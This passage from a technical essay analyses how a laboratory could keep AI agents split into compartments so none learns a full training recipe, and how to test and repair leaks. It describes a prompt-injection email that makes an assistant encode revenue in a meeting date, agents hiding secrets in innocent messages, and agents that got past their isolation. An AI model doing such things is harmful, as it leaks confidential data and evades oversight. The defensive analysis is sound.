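in every direction. The four changes together can have a length of at most 4, even if they all point the same way, so the noise is about five times as large as the strongest possible signal. Further steps would need still more noise for the same total guarantee. A company with 2,000 customers could use the same method comfortably, because the noise would be only about 1% of the largest possible signal.

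Treating each of the forty instances as a group does not solve the problem. The largest possible signal would rise to 40, but all ten instances in compartment A know part A, so its protection would weaken from ε = 0.5 to ε = 5. At ε = 5, the odds can change by a factor of up to 148.

Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy is suitable, partly because they want to protect different kinds of secrets. Shi and colleagues worry about somebody extracting a particular document from a module, so they recommend differential privacy to owners of sensitive data. Bhatt and colleagues reject it for company secrets that are spread over many related files, and Jayaraman and colleagues reject any method that keeps data apart only with some probability. The critics are right about the recipe, but differential privacy could still be a useful addition inside a compartment, for example to stop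 A's adapter from memorising a password.

*DOMBA*, by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, takes a related approach that does not rely on noise in the same way. It combines the predictions of two models so that the less confident one limits the result. If only one model has learned a secret, the combination should tend not to reveal it. What both models have learned still gets through, including a secret that has already spread to both sides.

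Either method mainly preserves lessons common to all the compartments, such as how to recover from a full disk. A model can learn the same lessons from the support instances' trajectories, which the laboratory can train on without adding noise.

### Controls inside one shared model

The loosest option is to train one model on everything and train it to answer according to who is asking. The operator then runs a single model and can change permissions without retraining several sets of weights. But the model's weights still contain information from all four parts, so the partition depends on how the model behaves.

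The most direct approach is to train a model to answer or refuse according to a role stated in the prompt. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with six models of up to 8 billion weights, in invented organisations with 20 roles. On requests adapted from a public dataset, the models answered 24 to 34% of the requests they should have refused, and refused 17 to 23% of those they should have answered. The task was harder than it needed to be, because software had assigned the requests to roles by grouping similar ones, which left some boundaries close to arbitrary. A rule about the optimiser schedule would be clearer, but even a much lower failure rate would be too high for a secret short enough to leak in a single answer.

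Another method acts on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the same question produces different activation patterns depending on the permission stated with it. They recorded the average pattern for each of five company departments. When a user asks something that looks risky, the method pushes the activations towards the pattern for that user's department and away from the others.

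They then tested prompts in which a user pretends to belong to another department. With an ordinary prompt, about 90% of these attacks succeeded. Adding written access rules to the prompt reduced that to about 30%, and steering the activations reduced it to 8–10%. This is a large improvement, but the researchers assume an attacker can ask unlimited questions, and so can keep trying until an attack works.

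Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, refined the technique by training small adjustments that act only on the activations most affected by permissions. In tests with hospital documents, between 0.0 and 2.5% of answers disclosed something the user was not allowed to know. The method is mainly for controlling how a model uses sensitive text already in its context. A hospital assistant needs some control of this kind because it has to read a full patient record to answer a permitted question about some of it, but an instance in compartment C has no comparable need for part A.

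Zhang and colleagues argue that knowledge is so entangled across a network that nobody can cleanly separate one user's secrets by dividing up its weights. Their argument applies to a model that has already learned everything together. It isn't an objection to separate adapters, which keep the secrets out of the common weights, so nobody has to disentangle them.

Controls on answers have a further weakness with agents, which do more than answer questions. An instance that knows part B may use it without writing a sentence that a control could recognise. It can also hide a secret in an innocent-looking message. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, an attacker's email contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and propose a meeting on the matching date. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May, which a filter for financial data would not flag.

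*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system in which a token in the request selects an adapter that reveals private information. Requests without the token get an answer with personal details masked. Masking names and addresses is much easier than recognising every hint about an optimiser schedule.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, explain why a password in the prompt is, by itself, a weak lock on a model's knowledge. A prompt is ordinary input, and someone who can fine-tune the model, or sometimes just show it good examples, may bring out the locked behaviour without the password. El Feghali and colleagues instead use a key that rearranges about 5% of the model's weights. They first train the model to work in both arrangements, then teach it private material only in the rearranged form. In a test with 400 invented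 biographies, the model recalled every fact with the key and none without it.

This is far stronger than an instruction to refuse, but the researchers tested it only on models with 180 million and 650 million weights. Developers also have to build it in from the start of training. The method is meant for models whose weights anybody can download. A laboratory that runs its agents on its own servers can keep compartment A's adapter off the machines that serve C, so a stolen key cannot unlock part A there.

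## Testing the separation and removing what has crossed

Separate stores, adapters and archives keep the four parts of the recipe apart only if every script opens the right folder and every label is correct. Mistakes will happen, so the laboratory needs tests to detect them and a way to remove whatever has crossed from one part to another.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique, harmless invented fact that the laboratory plants in one compartment to see whether it appears in another. For example, the laboratory might plant a note in compartment A saying that a run nicknamed Velvet Heron stopped at step 41,873. No such run exists, so an instance in compartment C that mentions it must have learned of it, directly or indirectly, from A's material.

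Each carrier should get its own canary, for example one in A's working store, one in the comments of a script and one in the trajectories. Any canary that turns up in C then shows where the leak began. The canary in the trajectories needs many copies in different wordings, because a single copy would poorly represent a finding that appears in 1,250 trajectories.

The auditor looks for canaries in memory, output and weights. A text search of memory finds exact copies. The search of output has to cover tool calls and drafts as well as the answers users see. In experiments for their privacy survey, Lin and colleagues probed a memory system 192 times for planted markers. Twice, the system retrieved the marker but the model did not repeat it, and three times the model wrote it but a checking program blocked the answer. An auditor who read only the delivered answers would have missed all five cases.

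Checking a model's weights for a canary requires a statistical test, because the model may have absorbed the canary without ever writing it. A program invents 1,024 facts of the same form and picks one at random to plant. After training, the auditor measures the probability the model assigns to each fact. If the model has learned nothing about the planted fact, that fact has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ranking first. Carlini and colleagues introduced this kind of ranking test in 2019. It may fail on a model trained by distillation, where average probabilities revealed almost no trace of the training records.

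Searching for the whole canary can also miss surviving pieces of it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored an invented code as three separate pieces, along with a public rule for joining them. None of the 1,248 memories they built this way contained the complete code, yet three small models reconstructed it in 62 to 99% of cases.

The most serious gap is that no canary resembles a paraphrased insight. Canaries are useless to the agents by design, so a dreaming job that merges notes will probably drop an odd remark about Velvet Heron while keeping advice that spreads because it helps, such as holding code below a fifth of the data. Insights can also still reveal their origins after names are removed. Lin and colleagues cite SkillLadder, a test of skills shared between simulated users, in which the strongest cleaning removed all the listed names but a skill's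 source could still be guessed more often than by chance.

One remedy is to plant a useful lesson in one compartment and test for it in another. Compartment A could work with an invented file converter that fails unless one of 16 settings is on, and its agents would record which one. The auditor then gives the converter to instances in compartment C for the first time. If they choose the right setting on their first try much more often than a fresh copy of the model does, the lesson has probably crossed, even if nobody can find a sentence about it. However, lessons about file converters may not spread between compartments in the same way as lessons about optimisers.

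### Two systems that differ in one compartment

A paired comparison tests for leaks without requiring the auditor to guess what they will look like. The laboratory runs the whole system twice, once with the real research in compartment A and once with a dummy project of the same size, and keeps everything else the same. The auditor then gives instances in C the same questions and tasks in both systems and looks for differences. This carries out the two imagined runs used to define noninterference.

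Saleh and colleagues built such pairs to study deletion. One agent received a secret code, wrote a summary of its records, and then had the original record deleted. Its twin went through the same steps but never received the code. When asked directly, the first agent gave the right code for 68% of 200 invented users, and for 64% of another 200 whose details came from unfamiliar templates. The twin never gave the right code, which rules out lucky guesses. The leak is unsurprising because the "summary" was a word-for-word copy of the records, but the design works for any kind of leak.

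Research output has no single right answer, so the laboratory needs a judge who is cleared for part A. The judge reads unlabeled work from C in both systems and guesses which system had the real data mixture. Over 100 independent pairs of systems, a judge guessing at random would be right 59 or more times less than 5% of the time.

A hundred answers from one pair of systems don't count as a hundred independent tests, because an early random difference between the two may affect everything that follows. The laboratory can repeat short runs with separate memories fairly cheaply, but repeating a training run costs much more, so a comparison of weights will usually include only a few pairs and detect only large effects. The method also flags harmless differences, such as a slower job queue, and may miss a leak that would have shown up only with a different mixture.

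### Questions about the recipe

A quiz measures more directly what an outsider could learn. The auditor asks an instance in C about parts A, B and D, then about how the parts fit together. The instance should answer some questions immediately and others after reasoning in writing, since a model may be able to combine facts with only one of these methods. The quiz should also include indirect questions, because agents in GATEMEM sometimes confirmed a deleted instruction that they would not repeat.

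A raw score is weak evidence of a leak, because a capable model may work out part of the recipe unaided. The auditor should compare it with the score of the baseline from the isolation guarantee, a fresh copy that has read only part C and has the same tools and time. If the baseline answers 30% of the questions about part B correctly and the instance in C answers 40%, the gap might indicate a leak, but with 100 questions each it could easily be chance. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five, at the usual 5% false-positive rate, takes about 350 questions each.

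The auditor should score pieces of an answer as well as the whole, because an instance that gives the right shape for the schedule but the wrong numbers has still disclosed something. When Saleh and colleagues removed one of the three pieces of a code from memory, no model recovered the full code, but the other two pieces still appeared in 66 to 100% of cases.

A quiz can cause a leak. An instance that is asked whether the new attention block needs smaller steps learns that there is a new attention block. The test therefore needs decoy questions about architectures that don't exist, and it should run on a copy of the system that cannot write to memory. Saleh and colleagues found that when a Qwen model had recovered a deleted code and the system saved it again, a later session produced the code in 76 of 76 cases, up from 64. The effect was small or mixed in the two other models. The quiz transcripts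 contain the labels of the questions, so they must stay out of the training archive.

An instance may also hold information that it doesn't reveal, because nobody asked the right question or because it withholds the answer. A relearning test can detect some of this. The auditor briefly trains a copy of the model on part A and checks whether it learns faster than a copy that never had access to part A. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had learned German and then switched to French relearned German faster than models that had started with English. They lost this advantage when the researchers replaced their earliest layers, so the traces of German were in the weights. The auditor must delete the test copy afterwards because it now contains part A.

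### What no hits in 300 probes means

If every probe has the same independent chance p of producing a disclosure, the chance that n probes produce none is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If each probe has a 1% chance of revealing a leak, the chance that 300 independent probes find none is about 5%. A clean result on 300 probes therefore puts the upper limit on the leak rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n clean probes, the limit is about 3/n.

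| Probes without a hit | Highest rate still plausible | Possible disclosures in 10,000 similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If a test of 300 questions produces no disclosures, an insider who then asks 300 similar questions could still have up to a 95% chance of getting at least one. An insider who chooses questions cleverly may have a higher chance, since the limit applies only to questions like those in the test.

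The limit also assumes that the probes are independent. If the 300 probes are 30 questions asked ten times each, and each question nearly always gets the same response, they provide little more information than 30 probes, and the limit is close to 10%. Asking many different questions is better than conducting long interrogations, at least for secrets in memory. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question.

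Information can cross in 12 directions, because each of the four parts has three foreign compartments. Testing each direction with 300 probes therefore takes 3,600 probes. To be 95% confident about all 12 limits at once, the laboratory would need about 545 probes per direction, or 6,540 altogether.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, define verified forgetting similarly. For a stated set of probes and channels, the chance that a probe exposes a deleted item must stay below a limit the evaluator sets before testing. They also require a control showing that the item was accessible before the deletion, because otherwise failing to find it afterward isn't evidence that the deletion worked.

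The control matters because scoring programs can miss disclosures. In one of Saleh and colleagues' tests, the models had to put their answer in one field, but the scoring program read another. It recorded no disclosures by two models, although about three-quarters of their replies contained the secret code. An auditor can catch such errors by giving the same probes to an instance in compartment A, which has the canary, and checking its answers by hand. If the program recognises only half of the disclosures there, the limit for C doubles from 1% to 2%.

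### When a result expires

A test result applies to one checkpoint and one version of each memory store. The next consolidation job may combine two notes that were harmless apart, and the next training run may cause the model to output a secret it had stored but not revealed, as happened with the Enron addresses after training on harmless facts. Deleted material can also return to a store through ordinary use. In one of Lin and colleagues' histories, a marker was absent at the sixth update after a deletion but present again at the tenth, when the original text re-entered the system. A filter that blocked this text kept the marker out.

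The laboratory should therefore record the checkpoint, store versions and tools that each result covers, and treat the result as invalid if any of them changes. This is manageable for stores that change once each weekend, but with a five-hour training cycle like Cursor's, the laboratory would have to run the 3,600 probes nearly five times a day, or about 17,000 in total.

The probes are easy to run because software can ask and score most of them. A paired comparison would need four extra training runs every five hours, each producing a twin of the latest checkpoint trained without one compartment's work. If the auditor also compares quiz scores in all 12 directions at the usual 5% error rate, a person will have to check about three false alarms a day. If testing takes two hours, either the agents use an untested model for two hours out of five, or the laboratory delays each release and loses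 some of the benefit of fresh training data. A laboratory that cannot manage this has to update less often.

### Tracing what came from a leak

Suppose an instance in C mentions Velvet Heron on a Tuesday. The logs show that on Monday of the previous week, an incorrect line in the launch script attached A's working store to one session in C. That session wrote notes and a training script. On Friday, the scheduled training job for C's adapter used the session's trajectory. Over the weekend, C's dreaming job merged the notes into a new store, and since the following Monday all ten instances in C have used the new store and the new adapter.

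The laboratory should first stop C's sessions from writing to memory, pause C's dreaming and training jobs, and hold back any tips on their way from C to the general store. This limits the damage but doesn't remove anything already stored. In Saleh and colleagues' experiments, a filter blocked every attempt by agents to re-save a deleted code, but a new session still produced the code in 68% of cases because an old summary contained it. Before anyone deletes anything, investigators cleared for both A and C should copy the logs, since the cleanup may destroy evidence.

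Next, they follow the labels forward from the wrong session to everything that may have received material from it.

| Descendant | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|
| Open sessions in C | Closes them and clears their caches |
| C's working store and the store from the weekend's dreaming job | Restores the version from before the wrong session, then reruns the job without affected sessions |
| The training script | Withdraws it and has a clean session write a new one |
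| C's adapter | Returns to the last clean version and retrains |
| Affected trajectories | Labels them {A, C} and removes them from C's training archive |
| Tips released from C since that Monday | Withdraws them and checks which sessions read them |

Caches are on the list because they can hold information that isn't in the text they came from. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model made different decisions when it used a cached state than when it recomputed that state from the same visible text. The cached state had kept information from the context in which the system built it.

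Tracing depends on complete logs. Lin and colleagues tested this on eight memories of 12 to 96 notes that a small model had written and linked. They recorded which older notes the system read before each write, then deleted some of those records. When they deleted half at random, the trace missed 36.9% of a note's descendants. When the deleted half formed one continuous gap, it missed 79.0%. With a quarter of the records deleted, the figures were 13.7% and 51.5%. A continuous gap does more damage because it can cut off a whole chain of notes. These figures count missed notes, not disclosed secrets, but they suggest that a laboratory should assume anything may have crossed on a day without logs.

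Where logs are missing, investigators can search for notes that resemble the secret. *MemCut* (2026) distinguishes two ways this search can fail. It may never reach a relevant note, or it may find the note but rank it too low for deletion. A wider search can fix only the first problem. According to Lin and colleagues, *MemCut* and a related benchmark both found that scattered fragments can be enough to reconstruct a secret after the explicit records are deleted.

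Removing only the originals would be a mistake for skills as well as notes. In a study by Lin, Hao and colleagues, an agent learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing all their descendants recovered more, but not all of it.

### Restoring clean memory

Deleting every descendant of a secret note can destroy most of a memory. In another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the system added five notes to a store that began with five. Deleting only the secret note left the secret recoverable in one of 24 cases. Deleting all its descendants removed the secret every time but also deleted the other four original notes, so none of the useful facts the researchers asked about survived. A store rebuilt without the secret kept those facts in 22 of 24 cases. Rebuilding is therefore better than deleting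 when clean sources still exist.

Deleting a source erases more derived memories when each summary covers more text. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that encrypts notes so that deleting a source makes every memory recorded as derived from it unreadable. Forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when LinEra summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. A dreaming job that reads 100 sessions at once would probably be even harder to repair, so small jobs with separate outputs are safer.

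Restoring an old version can also bring back what somebody deleted later. If C's store is restored to last Monday's version, it regains any secret that the laboratory removed on Wednesday. Lin, Hao and colleagues therefore require every rollback to apply all later deletions and access changes to the old version. The same probes should run before the deletion, after it, and after the restoration. Ding and colleagues hold that a persistent system must extend deletions to derived records at every stage.

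Some systems skip this work and tell the agent not to use a fact. Reglos, one of the systems in Lin and colleagues' survey, marks a retracted fact and instructs the model to avoid it. In its tests, the model stops using the fact. Lin and colleagues' main finding about withdrawal is that this does not show that the learned state, which includes summaries, skills and weights, has been cleaned. In a separate test with outdated company policies, a filter kept the old policy out of the agent's context, but notes the agent had written under that policy still influenced its decisions.

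### Retraining from shards

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this requires with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

1. Divide the training data into shards and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed each model its data in slices, and save a checkpoint after every slice.
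3. Combine the models' answers when the system is in use, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an example, return to the checkpoint before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

The removal is exact because none of the remaining weights ever depended on the example. With 20 shards, one deletion requires repeating at most 5% of the original training. Most of this saving disappears if the unwanted material is scattered across shards. Fifty affected trajectories, distributed at random, would touch about 92% of them.

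The laboratory's four adapters already work much like shards sorted by compartment. The leak into C affects only C's adapter, so the other three can stay as they are. If the laboratory saves a version every week and the leak occurred in week 20 of 25, it can restore the version from week 19 and retrain it on the clean trajectories from the last six weeks, about a quarter of the data.

None of this helps if the laboratory has trained the common base on the whole archive. Exact removal then requires going back to the last checkpoint from before that training. Keeping that checkpoint takes only storage and could save the laboratory an entire training run. Dividing the base into shards is less attractive because each model would learn from only a fraction of the data, and large language models need a lot of it.

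### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

Approximate unlearning takes less compute than retraining. Developers adjust the existing weights until the model stops producing the unwanted answers, for instance by spreading its probability across many possible replies. It is unclear whether this removes the knowledge or only suppresses it.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's activations on the same inputs before and after unlearning, in five languages. The activations stayed almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. The study concludes that unlearning left the deeper encoding of the sensitive knowledge largely intact.

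Suppressed knowledge often returns with further training. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that a little training on the deleted data quickly restores it, and more recent work finds that harmless data can do the same. A 2025 benchmark, BLUR, concluded that the main factor was how close the new data are in topic to the deleted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes this. In its experiments, the deleted facts returned after training on texts in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on texts about the same ones in a different format. The disagreement matters little to a partitioned laboratory, because its later trajectories will share both topic and format with the deleted ones. If the laboratory makes a model unlearn part A and then trains it on hundreds of ordinary configuration files that list data proportions, the real proportions may return.

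Long training may eventually erase the traces. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data without some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules, but for a while they could relearn most of them much faster than a network starting from random weights. After much longer training, this advantage disappeared. Artificial grammars are far simpler than a training recipe, and nobody knows how long a large model would need. A relearning test is the best available check, but its result, too, holds only until the next checkpoint.

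Unlearning can also help expose the data it was meant to remove. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can tell more accurately which records were in its training data than someone who can query only the original. The laboratory must therefore withdraw every copy of the old checkpoint. Approximate unlearning is still worth using to make accidental disclosure less likely while a clean model trains, but the unlearned weights should keep their old labels.

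### Work already done

Cleanup cannot undo the work that agents have already done with the knowledge. Suppose that, in the eight days before the discovery, C's instances learned that code must stay below a fifth of the data and used this to choose a new optimiser schedule. The laboratory can delete the note and retrain the adapter, but the schedule still reflects that limit and may already be in the real training run.

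Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a repair method that traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and repeats only those steps. It reduced the work needed for recovery, although some faults came back. In C, the laboratory would repeat the experiments that the instances chose after the wrong session and keep the earlier ones. Ding and colleagues argue that effects outside a system must remain traceable to the stored records that authorised them. Without those links, the laboratory would have to repeat all eight days. If the laboratory keeps the schedule instead, it should label the schedule {A, C} and accept that its guarantee for compartment C no longer covers that piece of part A.

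The laboratory cannot remove copies that have left the system. An engineer who read the answer on Tuesday remembers it, and an intruder who saved C's sessions still has them. Even after a second clean test, the laboratory has to treat that piece of part A as known to everyone who had access to C during those eight days.

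## Choosing how much the agents may share

A partition keeps some findings from agents that could use them. Before deciding how strict to make it, the laboratory needs a rough idea of how much those findings would help. The experiments on sharing had mixed results, and most of the gains came when agents were working on the same problem.

### Gains from shared notes

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system from MIT in which research agents take turns on one problem. When an agent finishes, it saves its code, logs and results in an archive. It also adds a summary to a research digest, covering what it tried, what it learned, what failed and what to try next. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads the digest first.

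In the main test, agents had to find a cheap way to copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others. The table shows the cost of the best solution in each run, averaged across runs with OpenAI's o3 model. The figure for Glia, an earlier system by the same group, comes from *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post about Engram.

| System | What one agent passes to another | Average cost |
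|---|---|---|
| One agent | Nothing | $902 |
| One agent that summarises its older context | Nothing | $765 |
| Glia: independent agents, best result counts | Nothing | $706 |
| A sequence of agents | The best code so far | $700 |
| Engram | Code, archive and digest | $662 |

Most of the improvement over a single agent came without any shared findings. Glia's independent agents reached a cost only 7% higher than Engram's. Still, the best published human solution cost $626, and Engram closed more than half of the gap between Glia's cost and that figure. On another problem, reordering database tables so that a model can reuse earlier computation, the two systems scored almost the same, at 0.721 and 0.719, though Engram needed fewer trials.

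In one run, the agents had a solution that cost $772. The next agent tried a different mathematical approach, which raised the cost to $1,104, and a follow-up attempt also failed. A later agent read in the digest why the others had tried this approach, repaired it, and brought the cost down to $644. Karimi and colleagues found that removing the digest did more harm than removing the archive. This makes secrecy harder to maintain, because the most useful thing an agent passes on is also short and easy to steal.

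But all of Engram's agents work on the same problem. In the four-part example, they would be in one compartment, where instances may already share everything. Engram is therefore good evidence for giving each compartment a lasting memory, but it provides little evidence about a store that all four compartments can read.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five of Anthropic's automated research agents look for ways to train a model out of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when they could read one another's results on a forum, and 17.1% without the forum. In a separate comparison, removing a survey of published research lowered the result more, from 29.4% to 20.7%.

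Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive. The starting scores of the two comparisons also differ by about as much as the forum seemed to add, so chance could explain much of the apparent gain. If the survey does matter that much, that favors a partition, because published research can go into the general store without risk.

Sharing might also make agents converge on the same ideas. In an earlier experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 used a common forum while they looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the copies closed 97% of the performance gap when each had a different starting direction, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Without assigned directions, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. *Automated Weak-to-Strong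 Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) measured this loss of variety, but the copies used the forum both with and without assigned directions, so the comparison cannot show whether sharing caused it.

Different starting points don't always help, either. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposals and the results were no better. Keeping agents apart might preserve variety for longer, but nobody has shown that this would improve the research.

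The largest reported gain came from the legal-software company Harvey, an Anthropic customer, whose agents' completion rates rose roughly sixfold with dreaming. Anthropic published Harvey's own figure without describing the tasks or the starting rate, which can have been at most about 17%. The lessons the agents remembered included workarounds for file types and patterns in using particular tools. A reviewed general store could hold most such lessons.

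### When more memory makes agents worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without a memory. They then had it consolidate lessons from those same puzzles, updating its notes after each one, with the correct solutions available throughout. Its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the experiments show that it is the success rate.)

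The damage came from repeatedly rewriting the memory, not from the solutions themselves, because a memory built from all of them in one pass kept the model at 100% accuracy. In a larger test with ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation.

Zhang and colleagues also changed what the model could do when it updated its notes.

| How new experience enters the memory | Accuracy |
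|---|---|
| The model rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| It adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| It adds and deletes notes but cannot rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It adds notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the raw records | 76.6% |

This helps explain Engram's success, since its agents add to the digest rather than rewriting it. More capable models also declined over time, but not always below their starting point. When agents managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%.

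The results on mixed material matter most for a partition. Zhang and colleagues found that memories built separately for each type of task worked better than memories built from all types together, and that batches that mixed tasks sped up the decline. Over a series of 15 science tasks, a memory that covered every task so far collected over-general rules about five times as fast as one that covered only the current task. A dreaming job over all four compartments would mix material in this way. However, nobody has published the same test on Anthropic's dreaming feature, which differs in that it keeps the original store.

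In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent learn one kind of task and then another, storing both sets of experience in one memory. In one game, the earlier experience raised success on the new task by 15 points, but the new experience then cut success on the old task by 10 points. The agent still had its old notes but found them less often because hundreds of similar new ones crowded them out.

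Success on the new task rose 15 points, from 32% with only that task's notes to 47% with both sets, but this was still below the 49% the same agent achieved with no memory.

Hu and colleagues tested an agent in a household simulation, where it had to clean an object and put it away. It succeeded 54% of the time without a memory and 80.5% with full records of similar jobs. Adding records of a simpler job that involved no cleaning lowered success to 71%. When the memory held short general lessons instead of full records, adding lessons from the simpler job raised success from 65.5% to 72%. They used one model and ran each condition twice, so the smaller differences may be noise.

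Isolation can therefore be harmless, or even helpful, when the other compartments' notes are mostly irrelevant, because those notes would take up space in the context and might lead the agent to follow a procedure that doesn't fit its problem. Detailed records work best on tasks similar to the one that produced them, so the two studies also suggest keeping such records in a compartment's own store and using the general store for short rules that apply everywhere. Some designers already divide memory for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the agents that direct the research use a memory of findings, and the agent that carries out the experiments uses a memory of code.

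None of these experiments had two teams whose results must fit together, as the results of parts B and C probably must. Isolation is likely to do the most harm in such cases. The 7% from the Engram test is not a useful estimate of that harm, because a poor match between B and C could ruin a training run.

### Five regimes for the four-part recipe

The table compares five ways the laboratory could run its forty instances. In all five, whoever runs the real training job can assemble the recipe, so the table lists who else could. It applies only if nobody trains the common base on the full archive, because that would make the first four the same as the fifth.

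| Regime | Guarantee that remains | Who else can assemble the recipe | How a breach would show | Likely loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting memory | An instance knows only its base weights and the current session's files | An intruder who captures sessions in all four compartments | A wrong file in the session's log; the instance forgets it when the session ends | Up to 7% in the Engram tests above, probably more over months |
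| Memory per compartment | An instance knows at most its own part and what that part implies | An intruder who reaches all four stores | A canary or label from another compartment in readable notes | Small, except where B and C must fit together |
| Adapter per compartment | The same, if each training job read only its own archive | Anyone who can load or merge all four adapters | A statistical test on the weights, perhaps weeks later | Small; may do better than notes alone, but every new base means retraining |
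| Memory per compartment, plus one-way flow from a reviewed general store | The same as for compartment memory, plus whatever the reviewers let through | An intruder who reaches all four stores, or perhaps a patient reader of many tips | A published tip that engineers can read and trace | Probably the smallest of the four partitions |
| Full sharing | No limit between agents, only at the edge of the system | Any instance, and anyone who captures one | Only when something leaves the system | None from isolation, but mixed notes can lower results |

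### Three months or three years

How long the secret must hold affects the choice, because a leak can cost the laboratory no more than the time that is left. A partition is worth its delay if

**reduction in the chance of a leak × weeks of lead that a leak would cost > weeks of delay**

Suppose isolation delays the result by two weeks and a leak would eliminate the whole period of secrecy. To justify the delay for a three-month secret, the partition has to lower the chance of a leak by at least 2/13, or about 15 percentage points. For a three-year secret, it has to lower the chance by only 2/156, or about 1.3 points. Both figures double if the leak would happen halfway through, because it would eliminate only half the period.

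For three months, a separate memory for each compartment is the natural choice. It keeps the kind of sharing that helped Engram, and it requires little more than four folders and a correct launch script. The laboratory can leave all weights frozen and lock the archive until the secret expires, so it never has to search weights for traces of the recipe. Adapters are rarely worthwhile over such a short period, because ten instances would produce only about 630 trajectories, and training and testing an adapter would take up some of the time.

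A general store is fairly safe for three months. If each compartment releases ten tips a month on the short form with 10,000 possible entries, its 30 tips over that period can carry at most about 400 bits, a tenth of the 4,000 bits that the written recipe might take. Working without lasting memory suits short jobs and the troubleshooting instances, and can still allow useful research. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes SimpleTES, a system for scientific discovery that deliberately carries no memory from one run to the next.

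Full sharing is defensible if even simple separation would cause a serious delay. A two-week delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of a leak by at least 15 percentage points, which is impossible for a laboratory that puts its chance of a leak in those three months at 10%. If separate folders would delay the work by only two days, a reduction of about three points would justify them.

**Over three years**, almost any partition that works is worth spending two weeks on, but it also has far more time to fail. Suppose the laboratory adopts six new base models in that period, and each has a 5% chance of having trained on the wrong archive. The chance of at least one such mistake is then 26%. Keeping a readable memory for each compartment helps here, because engineers can search it and restore an old version after a mistake. The laboratory should store new experience as separate records,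 because rewriting the memory every week for three years could erase useful details.

Adapters become more attractive as the archive grows. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that a frozen model with an external memory will not be enough for agents that run for long periods, because the memory either keeps growing or loses important information when compressed. They recommend also making infrequent updates to the model's own weights. Theirs is a position paper, not an experiment, and it does not address who may see the result of those updates. Infrequent updates would still suit a partition, since each one requires a new round of tests.

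The general store needs tighter limits over three years. At ten tips a month, one compartment could release 360 tips, which could carry about 4,800 bits, more than the whole recipe. Only a deliberate code would come close to this limit, but the support instances, which know no secrets, should still write most of the store. A ban on lasting memory is the easiest rule to keep up for years, but the agents would have to keep rediscovering old failures. It makes sense for the few sessions that handle the most valuable material.

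Full sharing is the hardest option to secure, because an intruder needs to capture only one session at any time in the three years. It is also hard to reverse, because a laboratory cannot take back what forty instances have already read and built on. A laboratory that starts with separate stores can still merge them later in an afternoon.

### The case against partitioning agents

A sceptic could accept all of this and still prefer to guard the system as a whole. The people who run the real training job know the full recipe, and the job's log records how the parts interact, so a thief would target those people or that log rather than collect hints from four groups of agents. A partition also needs reviewers, separate archives and thousands of test questions, and each extra script could introduce a mistake. The same staff could instead restrict network access, check who enters the building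 and monitor what leaves it. Agents may defeat the separation anyway, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did. The laboratory also loses discoveries that require information from two compartments.

The main reply is that a partition can limit the loss when the outer defences fail. Suppose an intruder has an independent 1% chance per year of capturing each of the forty instances. The chance of capturing at least one is 33%, which with full sharing is also the chance of losing the whole recipe. With four compartments, the intruder needs at least one instance in each, and the chance falls to about one in 12,000. The chance of losing some part is still 33%, so a partition does nothing for a laboratory that would be ruined by the loss of part B alone.

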